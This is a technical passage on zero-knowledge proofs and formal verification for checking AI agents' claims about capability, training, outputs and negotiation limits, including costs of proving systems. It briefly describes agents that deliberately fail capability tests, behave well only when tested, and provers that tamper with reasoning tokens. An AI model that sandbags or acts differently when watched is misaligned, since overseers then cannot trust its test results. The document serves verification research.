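One successful run is enough to prove that a model can do a task, but proving that it can't requires showing that it would fail with every combination of prompt, tools and time.

B can make a low score more convincing by choosing the prompts itself. It could also ask A to fine-tune the model (train it a little further) on similar tasks before the test. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes proofs that a developer carried out each step of fine-tuning correctly on committed weights and data, and names a method that changes only a small add-on to the model as the natural starting point. A could in principle combine such a proof with a test score to show that its agent still failed after an agreed amount of fine-tuning. A poor prompt would then no longer explain the low score, and deliberate failure would be harder to sustain, though different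 training might still bring out the ability.

Settling the dispute over the prize requires only a lower bound on A's capability, because A can gain by seeming stronger than it is but not by seeming weaker. Proofs of capability are much less useful to an agent that wants to show it is harmless.

### Claims about every possible input

Suppose a seller wants to prove that its agent will never accept less than 60, whatever the buyer writes. The seller can't test every message, because a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) could receive 10<sup>5,000</sup> different messages of 1,000 tokens. But it can add a filter, a short program that blocks any acceptance below 60 before it reaches the buyer. The claim is then about a few lines of code, which a verifier can check easily, though the seller must still show that the filter is in place. No simple filter can guarantee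 that an agent won't reveal a customer's secret in indirect wording, so that guarantee depends on the network itself.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) explains why such guarantees are hard to prove. It studies networks in which each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. If a verifier knew which units were on (passing on their totals), it could treat the network as a set of linear equations and inequalities, which computers handle well. But each unit can be on or off, so a network with *n* units has up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> patterns (about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> for 300 units), and in the worst case the verifier has to consider them all.

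Katz and colleagues report that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, like the map-colouring puzzle used earlier to illustrate zero-knowledge proofs. Anyone who finds an input that breaks the claim can quickly demonstrate it, but nobody knows a method that always finds such an input, or rules one out, in a reasonable time.

Worst cases do not always arise in practice. Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, considers a unit's on and off cases separately only when necessary, and often it isn't. They used it to prove several properties of 300-unit networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones, including that the system always outputs "no conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away.

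Researchers who verify transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, usually settle for an estimated range that is certain to contain every possible output. If every output in that range satisfies the claim, the claim is true. Otherwise, the claim may still be true, because the range can include outputs the model never produces. For example, suppose two numbers inside the model each lie between 0 and 2, and the verifier needs a simple upper limit on their product. Twice the first number is always high enough, but it gives 4 when the numbers are 2 and 0, although the product is 0. Twice the second number is exact in that case but has the same error when the numbers are 0 and 2. Such errors build up from layer to layer.

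Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, get tighter estimates by combining the two limits. They tested ten small models that judge whether a text is positive or negative. The claim in each test was that the model's verdict on one sentence would stay the same if the numbers representing some of the sentence's words changed slightly. This claim covers infinitely many inputs, all close to that sentence. They describe transformer verification as still at a very early stage.

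### Proofs from understanding how a model works

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried a different shortcut in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what procedure a trained network has learned. Researchers who know that procedure may be able to prove something about all inputs without running the model on each one.

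Gross and colleagues trained 151 tiny transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The task has about 17 million possible inputs, few enough to try them all. They found that the models paid most attention to the largest number and copied whatever they attended to, and that the order of the numbers hardly mattered. Checking only the sequences with at most three different numbers was therefore enough to prove a minimum accuracy over all inputs. Proofs that relied more on this explanation of how the models work took even less computation but guaranteed a lower minimum accuracy.

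| Type of proof | Proved minimum accuracy (average over models) | Arithmetic operations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 99.9% | About 140 trillion |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | About 34 million |
| Use more of the explanation to check fewer cases | 70.2% | About 2 million |

The models' true accuracy is 99.9%, so the shorter proofs understate it. No explanation accounts for every detail of a network, and a proof has to assume that the unexplained parts combine in the worst possible way, even if they mostly cancel out in practice. Gross and colleagues identify the build-up of these errors as a key obstacle to applying the method more widely.

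Later work has still used small models. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects. Their proof ran three times faster than trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They could not get any useful guarantee from earlier published explanations of how networks do this task, so an explanation that sounds convincing can still be too incomplete to support a proof.

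Researchers had to write all these proofs by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this work with a crosscoder, a second network that learns to describe the signals in all of a model's layers as combinations of separate features. The approach gave meaningful guarantees for individual layers of a small story-writing model, but the errors were too large to guarantee anything about the model as a whole.

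A better method of this kind would also work with secret weights. The prover could use its committed weights to calculate the guarantee inside a zero-knowledge proof, and reveal only the guarantee. But a guarantee of minimum accuracy covers only the average over inputs, and in a negotiation the other side chooses the input. If an agent keeps a secret in 95% of conversations, a determined opponent will look for the 5% in which it reveals the secret.

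### Claims about training

Suppose B accuses A's developer of training its model on B's private documents. The developer commits to its training data and proves that the committed weights result from running a stated training procedure on that data. A second proof shows that the data contains none of B's documents. An exact comparison would miss paraphrases, so the parties also have to agree on what counts as a copy.

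*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof for the last stage of training. The proof fails if the developer used a data sample that the agreed policy does not allow, skipped or reordered a training step, changed the settings, or exceeded a quota. The verifier learns that the developer followed the policy but does not see the samples. If the developer started from an existing model, that model might already have been trained on B's documents, so B would also need a proof about the original training.

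Proofs of training can reveal more than the developer wants. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that they hide the data and the model, but that to check the training procedure, which is often a trade secret, the verifier needs to know what it is.

Some claims concern only one feature of the training, such as differential privacy. In differentially private training, the developer limits the influence of each example and adds random noise, so that the finished model reveals little about any one person. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes proofs that the developer did both at every step. It also counts tests of a finished model, such as the one in *zkLLMPoT*, as audits of training. These tests take less computation because the amount does not depend on how long the training took, but they show only how the model performs, not what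 data or method produced it.

Governments increasingly use the total amount of computation used in training to decide which models to regulate. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, note that regulators currently rely on developers' own reports. They propose that a developer commit to a private training plan in advance and to intermediate results during the run, while observers monitor the traffic between the developer's machines. Zero-knowledge proofs would then link the plan, the results and the finished model without revealing the architecture. The proposal has 13 open problems, and Peigné and colleagues estimate that a working prototype would take about 36 months.

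An upper limit on computation is harder to prove than a lower one, for the same reason as with capability. A developer can prove facts about a training run it discloses, but this does not show that it carried out no other runs in secret.

### Goals and reservation values

An agent might also want to prove that it has no intention of exploiting the other side. There is no agreed procedure for computing a model's goals from its weights, so there is no computation for a proof to certify. B could test how A behaves when it has an opportunity to cheat, but A may behave well on the test and still cheat elsewhere, just as it may deliberately fail a hacking test.

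A reservation value is seldom a property of the weights, even though it is a single number and so looks more promising as a checkable statement. A company might use the same model to buy for two clients, one willing to pay up to 100 and the other up to 140. The digest is the same for both clients, but the reservation values differ. The value also depends on the buyer's alternatives. If another seller offers the same item for 90, the first client should no longer pay more than 90, even though neither the weights nor the instructions have changed.

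A buyer can commit to its instructions as well as its weights, then prove that the limit in those instructions is at most 100. But like any committed number, the limit may have been false from the start, and the agent may fail to obey it, as when Sonnet agents tried to accept loss-making deals.

The buyer can come closer to proving how its agent behaves by proving one of the agent's outputs. The parties agree on an exact question, such as "Will you buy this item for 105?", and the buyer proves that its committed weights, given its committed instructions, answer "no". This only shows how the agent answers one question in one wording, and the agent might still give in after an hour of bargaining. The proof is more useful if the parties agree beforehand that the answer will be final. It then shows that the buyer reported its agent's decision correctly, and the seller no longer has to predict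 what the agent would do later.

If the other seller has signed its offer of 90, the buyer can also prove that it holds a signed offer of 95 or less for the same item, without revealing who made it or the exact price. The signatures that Chiesa and colleagues require are easy to obtain in this situation. A seller who sees the proof has good reason to think the buyer will not pay more than 95, provided the offer is still open and its signer is not secretly working with the buyer.

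## How a zero-knowledge proof of a model's output works

A proof that committed weights produced a particular output can cover trillions of arithmetic steps, but the verifier repeats almost none of them. The prover converts the model's run into exact arithmetic on whole numbers, commits to those numbers, and then answers a few random questions about them. If any step was wrong, at least one answer will almost certainly fail a check.

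*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) gives a complete design of this kind and tests it on three Qwen language models, each with about 30 billion publicly available weights. Its proofs are sound but not zero-knowledge, because each one leaks a little about the weights. Sable therefore illustrates every step except the last, which hides the weights.

Sable's statement specifies the digest, the input, the output, the rule for choosing words and a random number that the verifier supplies. It also specifies when a reply ends, because otherwise any shortened reply would pass too. For example, an agent that wrote "I accept, but only if you pay today" could present a valid proof that it wrote "I accept".

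### From floating-point numbers to whole numbers

Computers usually run language models in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, so adding 4 twice leaves 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Graphics chips group their additions differently depending on the software and on how many requests they handle at once, so the same model can give slightly different numbers for the same prompt. A small difference can change which word scores highest, which can change the words that follow.

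A proof needs a calculation with exactly one right answer, so the prover replaces each number with a whole number and a scale. A weight of 0.37 becomes 47 in units of 1/128, and an input of 1.62 becomes 104 in units of 1/64. Their product is 4,888 in units of 1/8,192, or 0.597, while the true product is 0.599. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* measured six provers, all of which work on models converted in some similar way.

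In Sable, the weights and the inputs to each matrix product are whole numbers from −127 to 127, and every scale is a power of two. Solberg also fixes an exact rule for every rounding, every table and every choice of word, and proves that the resulting integer model has at most one valid output. If a number grows too large for its format, there is no valid output and an honest prover must give up. Solberg found no such cases in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or in deliberately strange inputs, such as one token repeated 4,096 times.

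### Equations over a finite field

The prover then writes the integer model as a long list of additions and multiplications, called an arithmetic circuit. The arithmetic takes place in a finite field, here the whole numbers modulo a prime. Modulo 101, for example, numbers wrap round after 100, so 60 + 50 is 9. As in ordinary arithmetic, every number except 0 has a reciprocal, and a quadratic equation has at most two solutions unless it is true for every number. Two different quadratics can therefore agree at no more than two points, which makes random checks effective. Sable's prime is 2,130,706,433, which is small enough for a graphics chip to handle each number in a single 32-bit word.

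The prover commits to the weights once and, for each run, to the intermediate values it will need. Opening a plain hash commitment reveals everything inside it, but here the prover has to reveal only a single combination of the weights and show that it is correct. Sable first encodes the data with an error-correcting code that doubles its length, so that a change anywhere in the data alters many places in the encoded version. It then hashes the encoded data in small pieces, combines those hashes in a tree of further hashes, and derives the digest from the hashes near the top.

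To open a combination, the prover repeatedly folds the coded data in half using random numbers from the verifier, until only a few values remain. The verifier spot-checks the folding at 153 random positions. By Solberg's analysis, each spot check has at least a 28% chance of exposing a false opening, so the chance that all 153 miss it is at most about one in 10<sup>22</sup>.

### Checking a matrix product

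Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication. In a tiny example, the weights *W* have rows (2, 1) and (3, 4), and the inputs *X* have rows (1, 5) and (2, 3). Each entry of the product *C* is a row of *W* multiplied by a column of *X*, so the bottom-right entry is 3 × 5 + 4 × 3 = 27. The rows of *C* are (4, 13) and (11, 27).

A verifier that can see all three matrices can check the product without redoing the multiplication. It picks a random vector, say (3, 8), and multiplies it by *X* to get (43, 30). Multiplying that by *W* gives (116, 249), and multiplying the original vector by *C* also gives (116, 249). If the prover claimed that the last entry of *C* was 26, the final number would be 241 instead of 249, and the check would fail. Modulo 101, this error would escape only if the second number in the random vector were 0, which has a 1 in 101 chance, and no wrong product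 is more likely to pass. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the check takes about 3 million multiplications, while calculating the product the ordinary way takes a billion.

The verifier can't use this check when the weights are secret, and for a large model it still involves every weight. The sumcheck protocol, which dates from the early 1990s, reduces it to a question about one number. The verifier picks two random numbers, here 3 and 2, and uses them to blend the rows of *W* and the columns of *X*. Blending the rows with 3 means adding −2 times the first to 3 times the second, which gives (5, 10). Blending the columns with 2 means adding −1 times the first to 2 times the second, which gives (9, 4). The same two operations turn *C* into the single number 85. If *C* is right, 5 × 9 + 10 × 4 must also be 85, which it is.

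The verifier cannot check that sum directly, because the 5 and the 10 come from secret weights. One round of sumcheck goes as follows:

1. The prover draws a straight line through each pair. The line 5 + 5*t* equals 5 when *t* is 0 and 10 when *t* is 1, and the line 9 − 5*t* equals 9 and 4 at the same points.
2. It multiplies the lines to get *h*(*t*) = 45 + 20*t* − 25*t*² and sends the three coefficients.
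3. The verifier checks that *h*(0) + *h*(1) = 45 + 40 = 85.
4. It picks a random value of *t*, say 6, and calculates *h*(6) = −735.
5. The prover opens the weights' line at 6, which is 35. The verifier works out the inputs' line from *X* itself, which is −21, and checks that 35 × −21 = −735.

The 35 is a linear combination of the four weights (10 × 2 − 12 × 1 − 15 × 3 + 18 × 4), so the prover can open it from the weight commitment. In later layers, *X* is the output of an earlier layer, so the −21 becomes a claim about that layer. The verifier checks that claim in the same way, working from the model's answer back to the prompt.

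If the prover claims 26 instead of 27, *C* blends to 79. The true sum is still 85, so the prover has to send a false quadratic whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 79. The false quadratic can agree with the true one at no more than two values of *t*, so the verifier misses the lie with a probability of at most 2 in 101. The blending also hides the error if either blending number is 0, which has a probability of almost 2 in 101. The total chance of accepting the wrong product is therefore below 4%.

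Each round halves the number of entries in a row. The blended rows here have two entries, so one round is enough, while a row of 5,120 numbers, the width of the layers in Qwen2.5-32B, takes 13 rounds. Sable picks its random numbers from an enlarged field with about 2 × 10<sup>37</sup> elements, which lowers the chance of error in 13 rounds to about one in 10<sup>36</sup>.

### Looking up everything else

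Other steps are not sums of products. Each layer applies an activation function, a fixed curve, to many of its numbers. Attention, the step in which each word draws on earlier ones, uses softmax, which turns scores into shares by taking exponentials. For these steps, the prover uses a public table that lists every allowed input with its correct output, and proves that each input-output pair from the run is in the table.

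Sable combines all its tables into one with 67 million rows. Its softmax table is indexed by how far a score falls below the highest score. The table has no rows for negative gaps, so a prover that understated the highest score would find no row for the true highest score. The verifier must know the tables' contents independently, since a prover that supplied its own tables could put a false value in one.

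A run involves billions of lookups, and the prover covers them with a single equation about fractions. First, a random number combines each row of the table, and each lookup, into a single value. Suppose the table's values are 3, 5 and 7, and the run looked up 3, 3 and 7. Then, for every number *z* that does not make a denominator zero,

1/(*z* − 3) + 1/(*z* − 3) + 1/(*z* − 7) = 2/(*z* − 3) + 0/(*z* − 5) + 1/(*z* − 7).

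The left side has one fraction for each lookup. The right side has one for each row of the table, and its numerator is the number of times the run used that row. The prover commits to these counts before the verifier picks *z*. If the run had used a 6, which is not in the table, the left side would include 1/(*z* − 6), and no set of counts could make the two sides equal for more than a few values of *z*.

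Rounding works this way too. To show that dividing *x* by 4 and rounding gives *c*, the prover shows that *x* + 2 − 4*c* is 0, 1, 2 or 3 by looking up its value in a table of those four numbers. If *x* is 20 and *c* is 5, the value is 2, which is in the table.

### Results that are true only modulo the prime

This rounding check can accept a wrong answer. Suppose the prover claims that 20 divided by 4 is 30. Then *x* + 2 − 4*c* is 22 − 120 = −98, which is 3 modulo 101. The verifier accepts the claim because 3 is in the table, but the equation holds only modulo 101, not for ordinary integers.

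The fix is to limit the size of every number. If *x* lies between 0 and 40, and another lookup shows that *c* lies between 0 and 10, then *x* + 2 − 4*c* lies between −38 and 42. No number in that range can wrap around to 0, 1, 2 or 3, so only the correct *c* passes.

In a large model, a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can exceed 500 million, about a quarter of Sable's prime, which leaves little room to spare. Solberg attaches limits to every equation and proves that, within them, an equation holds modulo the prime exactly when it holds for ordinary whole numbers. Without one of these limits, a prover could pass off a sum of squares of 130,050 as a number close to 2, because 130,050 × 2<sup>14</sup> is the prime plus 32,767. An early version of Sable lacked one of the limits, and a random search during development found false results that satisfied its equations.

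The counts in a lookup can also wrap. If a run used the false value 6 exactly 101 times, the left side would gain 101/(*z* − 6), which is zero modulo 101, and the error would go undetected. A proof for 16,384 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B makes about 720 billion lookups, more than 300 times Sable's prime. Solberg therefore splits them into groups of at most 1.07 billion, each with its own counts.

Sable's guarantee also assumes that the committed weights lie between −127 and 127. Anyone can confirm this for a public model by repeating the conversion. An agent with secret weights would have to prove the range once, when publishing the commitment, and Solberg has not built that proof.

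### Removing the conversation

So far, the verifier has had to be present throughout the protocol to supply random numbers one at a time. The Fiat–Shamir transform lets the prover generate them instead. Whenever the protocol needs a random number, the prover hashes the statement and everything it has sent so far and uses the result. The prover cannot know the number before fixing its messages, because changing any message changes the hash. The finished proof is a single file that anyone can check later by recalculating the hashes. A seller could send the same file to a buyer and to an arbitrator.

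But the prover can now try to cheat in private as often as it likes. With arithmetic modulo 101, a prover with a 4% chance of getting a wrong product accepted could keep changing its messages and hashing again, and would succeed after about 25 attempts. Real systems must make the chance so small that no feasible number of attempts is likely to succeed. For each attempt, Sable also requires the prover to solve a new puzzle, which takes about a billion hashes, before it learns which 153 positions the verifier will check. Solberg estimates that a prover able to compute 2<sup>64</sup> hashes (18 billion billion) would have about a one in 700 billion chance of proving something false. One step of that analysis combines published theorems in a way that no published theorem covers, as far as Solberg knows.

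Hashing also determines the randomness used to choose the model's words. Sable derives this randomness from the verifier's random number and the statement, so an agent cannot generate many replies and prove only the one it likes. The agent could still refuse to answer until the verifier's number happened to produce a favourable reply, so Solberg suggests that clients count refusals.

### Masking the weights

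The verifier in the matrix example learns that the four weights, multiplied by 10, −12, −15 and 18 respectively, add up to 35. This is one equation in four unknowns, and four independent equations would reveal every weight. Enough unmasked proofs about a real model would likewise reveal its weights.

To prevent this, the prover masks its messages with random polynomials. Before the round begins, it commits to a random quadratic, say *m*(*t*) = 60 + 33*t* + 7*t*², and announces that *m*(0) + *m*(1) is 160, or 59 modulo 101. The verifier picks a random multiplier, 4, and the prover sends *m*(*t*) + 4*h*(*t*), which is 38 + 12*t* + 8*t*² modulo 101. The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1, which are 38 and 58, add up to 59 + 4 × 85, or 96 modulo 101. Because *m* was random, the verifier learns nothing about *h* from the three coefficients except the sum of 85, which it already knew. The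 prover cannot use *m* to hide a false sum, because it fixed *m* before it knew the multiplier.

The prover must also hide the opened value of 35. It can mix random numbers into the data before committing to it, so that every value it opens includes a random part that the verifier cannot remove. Solberg lists these and a few other changes that would make Sable zero-knowledge. Each is standard, but the combination needs a new security analysis. Until then, Sable is suitable for auditors of public models but not for an agent whose weights are secret.

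Other systems already hide the weights. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) does so for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer separately and links the layers by commitments to the values that pass between them, so several machines can work at once. Its measurements of complete layers cover only networks much narrower than GPT-2. The largest example is FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that Solberg compares with Sable. It hides the roughly 400 billion weights of Llama 4 Maverick, and a proof-checking program has confirmed its protocol's main guarantees. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, while a Sable proof covers the whole reply.

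### What whole numbers cost in accuracy

Converting a model to whole numbers changes its behaviour. Solberg compared four versions of Qwen2.5-32B on perplexity, MMLU and GSM8K. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Version of Qwen2.5-32B | Perplexity | Same top choice of next token as the original | MMLU | GSM8K |
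|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (16-bit floating point) | 5.151 | 100% | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| 8-bit floating point | 5.186 | 95.5% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| 8-bit integers (SmoothQuant) | 5.231 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 88.2% |
| Sable's integer model | 5.580 | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |

Sable's perplexity is 8.3% above the original's. It scores 1.4 points lower on MMLU and 0.6 points lower on GSM8K, and its most likely next token differs from the original's about one time in seven when both are given the same text. The other two compressed versions stay much closer to the original, so shrinking numbers to 8 bits does not by itself explain the loss. Two Qwen3 models had similar results, losing 1.4 to 1.7 points on both tests. The integer version of Qwen3-32B also started 527 of its 1,319 mathematics answers with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 92 for the original.

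More precise softmax and activation tables did not reduce the perplexity gap in Qwen2.5-32B. Wang also found that using tables for these functions barely affects accuracy, changing perplexity by less than 0.0001 on small models. The matrix products seem to matter more. Solberg found that storing the numbers that attention compares in 12 bits instead of 8 would close 37% of the gap, but the proof would take longer. Setting the scales of those numbers more carefully closed 23% of the gap in one Qwen3 model and 53% in the other, without lengthening the proof.

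The proof is about the integer model, and the floating-point original may produce text that the integer model would not, so an agent should also use the integer version in the negotiation. Solberg wrote software that runs the integer version, and when handling 32 requests at once it generates text at 79% of the speed of the 8-bit floating-point version. When an agent claims a minimum capability, the integer model's lower accuracy mostly harms that agent. A drop of 1.4 points is about three tasks in a 200-task test, which could make a borderline agent fail, but the other side can still rely on a pass because the integer model did solve the tasks.

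### Checking floating-point steps directly

A prover could also leave the model in floating point and check that its rounding errors are no larger than they should be. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system that does this. The paper is the unreviewed work of an independent researcher, not of Anthropic. The provider runs its usual software and commits to the inputs and outputs of each matrix product and attention step. The proof recalculates a random sample of steps from their recorded inputs, so errors do not build up from step to step, and checks that each recorded output is close enough to the exact one.

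Song calculates a margin of error for each step from the sizes of the numbers that go into it, because no fixed percentage of the result would suit every step. In bf16, a common 16-bit format, rounding can change a number by about 0.4%. If a step subtracts 99 from 100, each number may be off by about 0.4, so an honest result could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.8 instead of exactly 1. A margin of 1% could reject an honest result, while a margin of 80% would accept anything from about 40 to 358 when a step adds 99 and 100. Song's method allows an error of about 0.8 in both cases. In tests on five models, 1.85 million honest blocks of matrix calculations all passed.

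The guarantee is much weaker than Sable's. With the default settings, the system is designed to catch a provider only if at least half of the computing work is outside the margins, or if at least half of the tokens break the rule for choosing words. The work is counted separately for reading the input and for generating the reply. Song says that a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. The aim is to catch companies that save money by secretly running a cheaper model.

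The outcome of a dispute may depend on one word. The tokens include the model's hidden reasoning, so an agent that reasons for 500 tokens and then answers "no" could change that answer to "yes" and stay far below the limit. Song lists such tampering among the things the system does not try to prevent. Lowering the limit to 10% would take 2,073 sampled checks instead of 315 and would still allow this change. The system aims to hide the weights, but Song has not yet proved that its fastest version is zero-knowledge.

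### From single answers to a test score

A test score combines many statements of the kind that Sable proves. Suppose A must show that its committed weights solve at least 160 of 200 tasks but wants to keep its answers and exact score private. For each task, the proof covers one run of the model and a grade *g*, which must be 1 if the answer matches the key and 0 otherwise.

Two equations are enough to fix the grade *g*, so the prover cannot misreport it. Let *d* be the answer minus the key. The prover supplies a number *u* and shows that *g* = 1 − *du* and that *dg* = 0. If the answer is right, *d* is 0, so the first equation makes *g* 1 whatever *u* is. If the answer is wrong, the second equation makes *g* 0, and the prover satisfies the first by setting *u* to the reciprocal of *d*. For an answer of 27 and a key of 30, *d* is −3, or 98 modulo 101, and *u* is 67, because 98 × 67 is 1 modulo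 101.

The prover then adds up the grades without revealing them, subtracts 160, and looks up the result in a table of the numbers from 0 to 40. A total of 163 gives 3, which is in the table. A total of 158 gives −2, which is 2,130,706,431 in Sable's arithmetic, so the lookup fails. B learns that A passed, but not whether it solved 160 tasks or 200.

Proving all 200 runs at once would be unwieldy. A can instead prove each run separately, then make a final proof that it has checked all 200 proofs, that they all refer to the same weights, and that at least 160 of the grades are 1. This is possible because checking a proof is itself a computation, and a fairly short one. A sends B only the final proof, so it doesn't matter if the separate proofs leak information about the weights. Solberg plans to add this kind of final proof to Sable but has built only its first component, which proves that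 the prover calculated hashes correctly.

Joining 200 proofs adds little chance of error, because the total is at most the sum of the chances for each proof. That sum is still far below the chance that a weaker agent passes the test by luck.

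## What proofs cost for large language models

At late-2026 speeds and prices, an agent could prove its score on a 500-task test for about $32 of computing time if it ran on a model with about 32 billion weights and did not need to hide the weights. Proving one answer would cost about 6 cents.

Older estimates were far higher. *TopLoc* (2025), which proposes a more efficient way to check a model's output, says that a 2,000-token reply would take about 23 days to prove and 18 days to check, or roughly 2,000 times 986 seconds and 2,000 times 803 seconds. Solberg gives the same two times for zkLLM, a 2024 system, but 986 seconds is the time to commit to a 13-billion-weight model, and 803 seconds is the time to prove one run over 2,048 tokens. *TopLoc* therefore seems to have counted the one-off commitment time again for every token and to have treated proving time as checking time. It also assumed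 that each token of the reply needs its own proof.

Newer provers cover a whole reply at once. Sable takes 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens of prompt and reply for Qwen2.5-32B, and one processor core checks the proof in 19 seconds.

### Systems from 2024 to 2026

The table's figures for zkLLM, zkGPT, DeepProve and Attestable come mainly from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. Those for FlashProve come from Solberg and from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) measured zkLLM's checking time on a model with 7 billion weights in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. The A100, H100 and RTX PRO 6000 are Nvidia graphics chips, listed from oldest to newest. A dash means that these sources give no figure.

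| System | Model and number of weights | Tokens proved | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Weights hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion | 2,048 | One A100 | 803 s | Under 200 kB | 2.4 s (7-billion model) | Yes |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, 0.12 billion | Probably 32 | 16-core processor | 21.8 s | – | – | Yes |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3, 0.27 billion | Whole sequence | Server processor | Up to 86 tokens a minute | – | 1 to 3.7 s | Described as zero-knowledge |
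| Attestable (2026, company's figures) | Gemma 4, 31 billion | – | One H100 | 53 tokens a second | 4.4 to 7.9 MiB | – | Described as zero-knowledge |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion (16 billion used per token) | 24 separate windows of 1,024 | One H100 | 223 s | 18.8 MB per window | 17 to 21 s per window | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B, 32.5 billion | 4,096 | One RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s | No |
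| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B, 32.5 billion | 16,384 | One RTX PRO 6000 | 397.5 s | 345.7 MiB | 40.2 s | No |

Solberg compares systems by dividing proving time by the number of tokens and by the number of weights the model uses for each token. On this measure, zkLLM took 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) in 2024. FlashProve takes 0.56 and Sable takes 0.48 to 0.75 on Qwen2.5-32B, so Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM. Part of the gain comes from hardware, since Sable's chip has 3.5 times as many cores as an A100 and runs them faster.

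Anthropic, which developed FlashProve, also reports a large improvement over an earlier system, VerInf, on the same model. VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of Llama 4 Maverick, while FlashProve needs about 9 seconds of chip time for each window of 1,024 tokens, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

Attestable's figures are the least certain in the table. The company has not published its code, and its announcement does not name the proof system or include a security analysis. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* concludes that outsiders cannot check Attestable's security claims, and notes that the prover handles at most 16,000 tokens, one sixteenth of Gemma 4's context window. The claimed speed is plausible, because it works out to about 0.6 picoseconds on Solberg's measure, close to the figures for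 FlashProve and Sable.

At the *AViD Workshop 2026*, Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois discussed how his group and others had narrowed the gap between proving and running a model over the previous two years. According to the workshop report, real-time proofs for frontier models are increasingly plausible in the coming years.

### Why proving takes much longer than running

A prover must account for a model's intermediate values, most of which ordinary inference can discard once the next layer has used them. For a 4,096-token run of Qwen2.5-32B, Sable commits to about 83 billion intermediate values, more than twice the number of weights, and makes 108 billion table lookups. Encoding and hashing a value for the commitment takes far longer than the multiplication that produced it.

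Provers also make poor use of AI chips, whose fastest circuits multiply matrices of 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. A proof needs exact arithmetic on wider numbers. zkLLM and zkGPT use numbers about 256 bits wide, and multiplying two of them takes many smaller operations. Newer systems are faster partly because they use narrower numbers, which are 64 bits wide in FlashProve and 31 bits wide in Sable. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, provers left the matrix circuits idle until very recently.

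Attention becomes the largest part of the proving work in long texts, because it compares each token with every earlier one. Qwen2.5-32B does this in 40 parallel heads in each of its 64 layers. That comes to about 21 billion comparisons for 4,096 tokens and 344 billion for 16,384 tokens, and Sable commits to one number per comparison. Sable proves four 4,096-token sequences together in 253 seconds, but takes 398 seconds for a single sequence of 16,384 tokens.

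Memory limits the length of text the prover can handle. For a 16,384-token sequence, Sable commits to about 600 billion intermediate values, which would fill 2.4 terabytes at four bytes each. The chip has 96 gigabytes, so Sable processes one layer at a time and recalculates values when it needs them again instead of storing them. It still ran out of memory on a 32,768-token sequence, and on eight 4,096-token sequences in one proof.

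Some of the prover's work, such as opening its commitment to the weights, hardly depends on the length of the text. This is why proving four sequences together takes Sable only 2.7 times as long as proving one. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* measured six provers and found that the slowest operation varied with the proof system and the length of the input. A chip that speeds up one operation may therefore do little to shorten the total proving time, because another operation becomes the bottleneck.

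### What the overhead figures compare

Proving overhead is the time to prove a computation divided by the time to run it. Sable's overhead is 41 to 50 compared with Solberg's own software for running the integer model, and about 90 compared with SGLang, a widely used program, running an ordinary 8-bit version of the same model. Song puts FlashProve's overhead at 71 to 93 for prefill, the stage in which a model reads its prompt. Help Net Security reports nearly the same range, about 72 across runs and 94 at the heaviest load.

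Comparing proving with prefill makes the overhead look relatively high, because a model reads prompt tokens in parallel but writes its reply more slowly, one token at a time. Sable's proving time depends on the total length and hardly at all on how much of it is reply. Solberg's tests used about 4,080 prompt tokens and 16 reply tokens. If 2,000 of the 4,096 tokens were reply instead, running the model would take about 5 seconds of chip time per request at the speed Solberg measured when serving 32 requests at once, and the overhead would fall to a factor of about 17.

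The ratio is also lower when the software running the model is slow. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Sable's overhead on it is 17 to 21, largely because Solberg's software generates replies five times more slowly with this model than with Qwen3-32B. Compared with reading the prompt alone, the overhead for a 4,096-token proof is 41.

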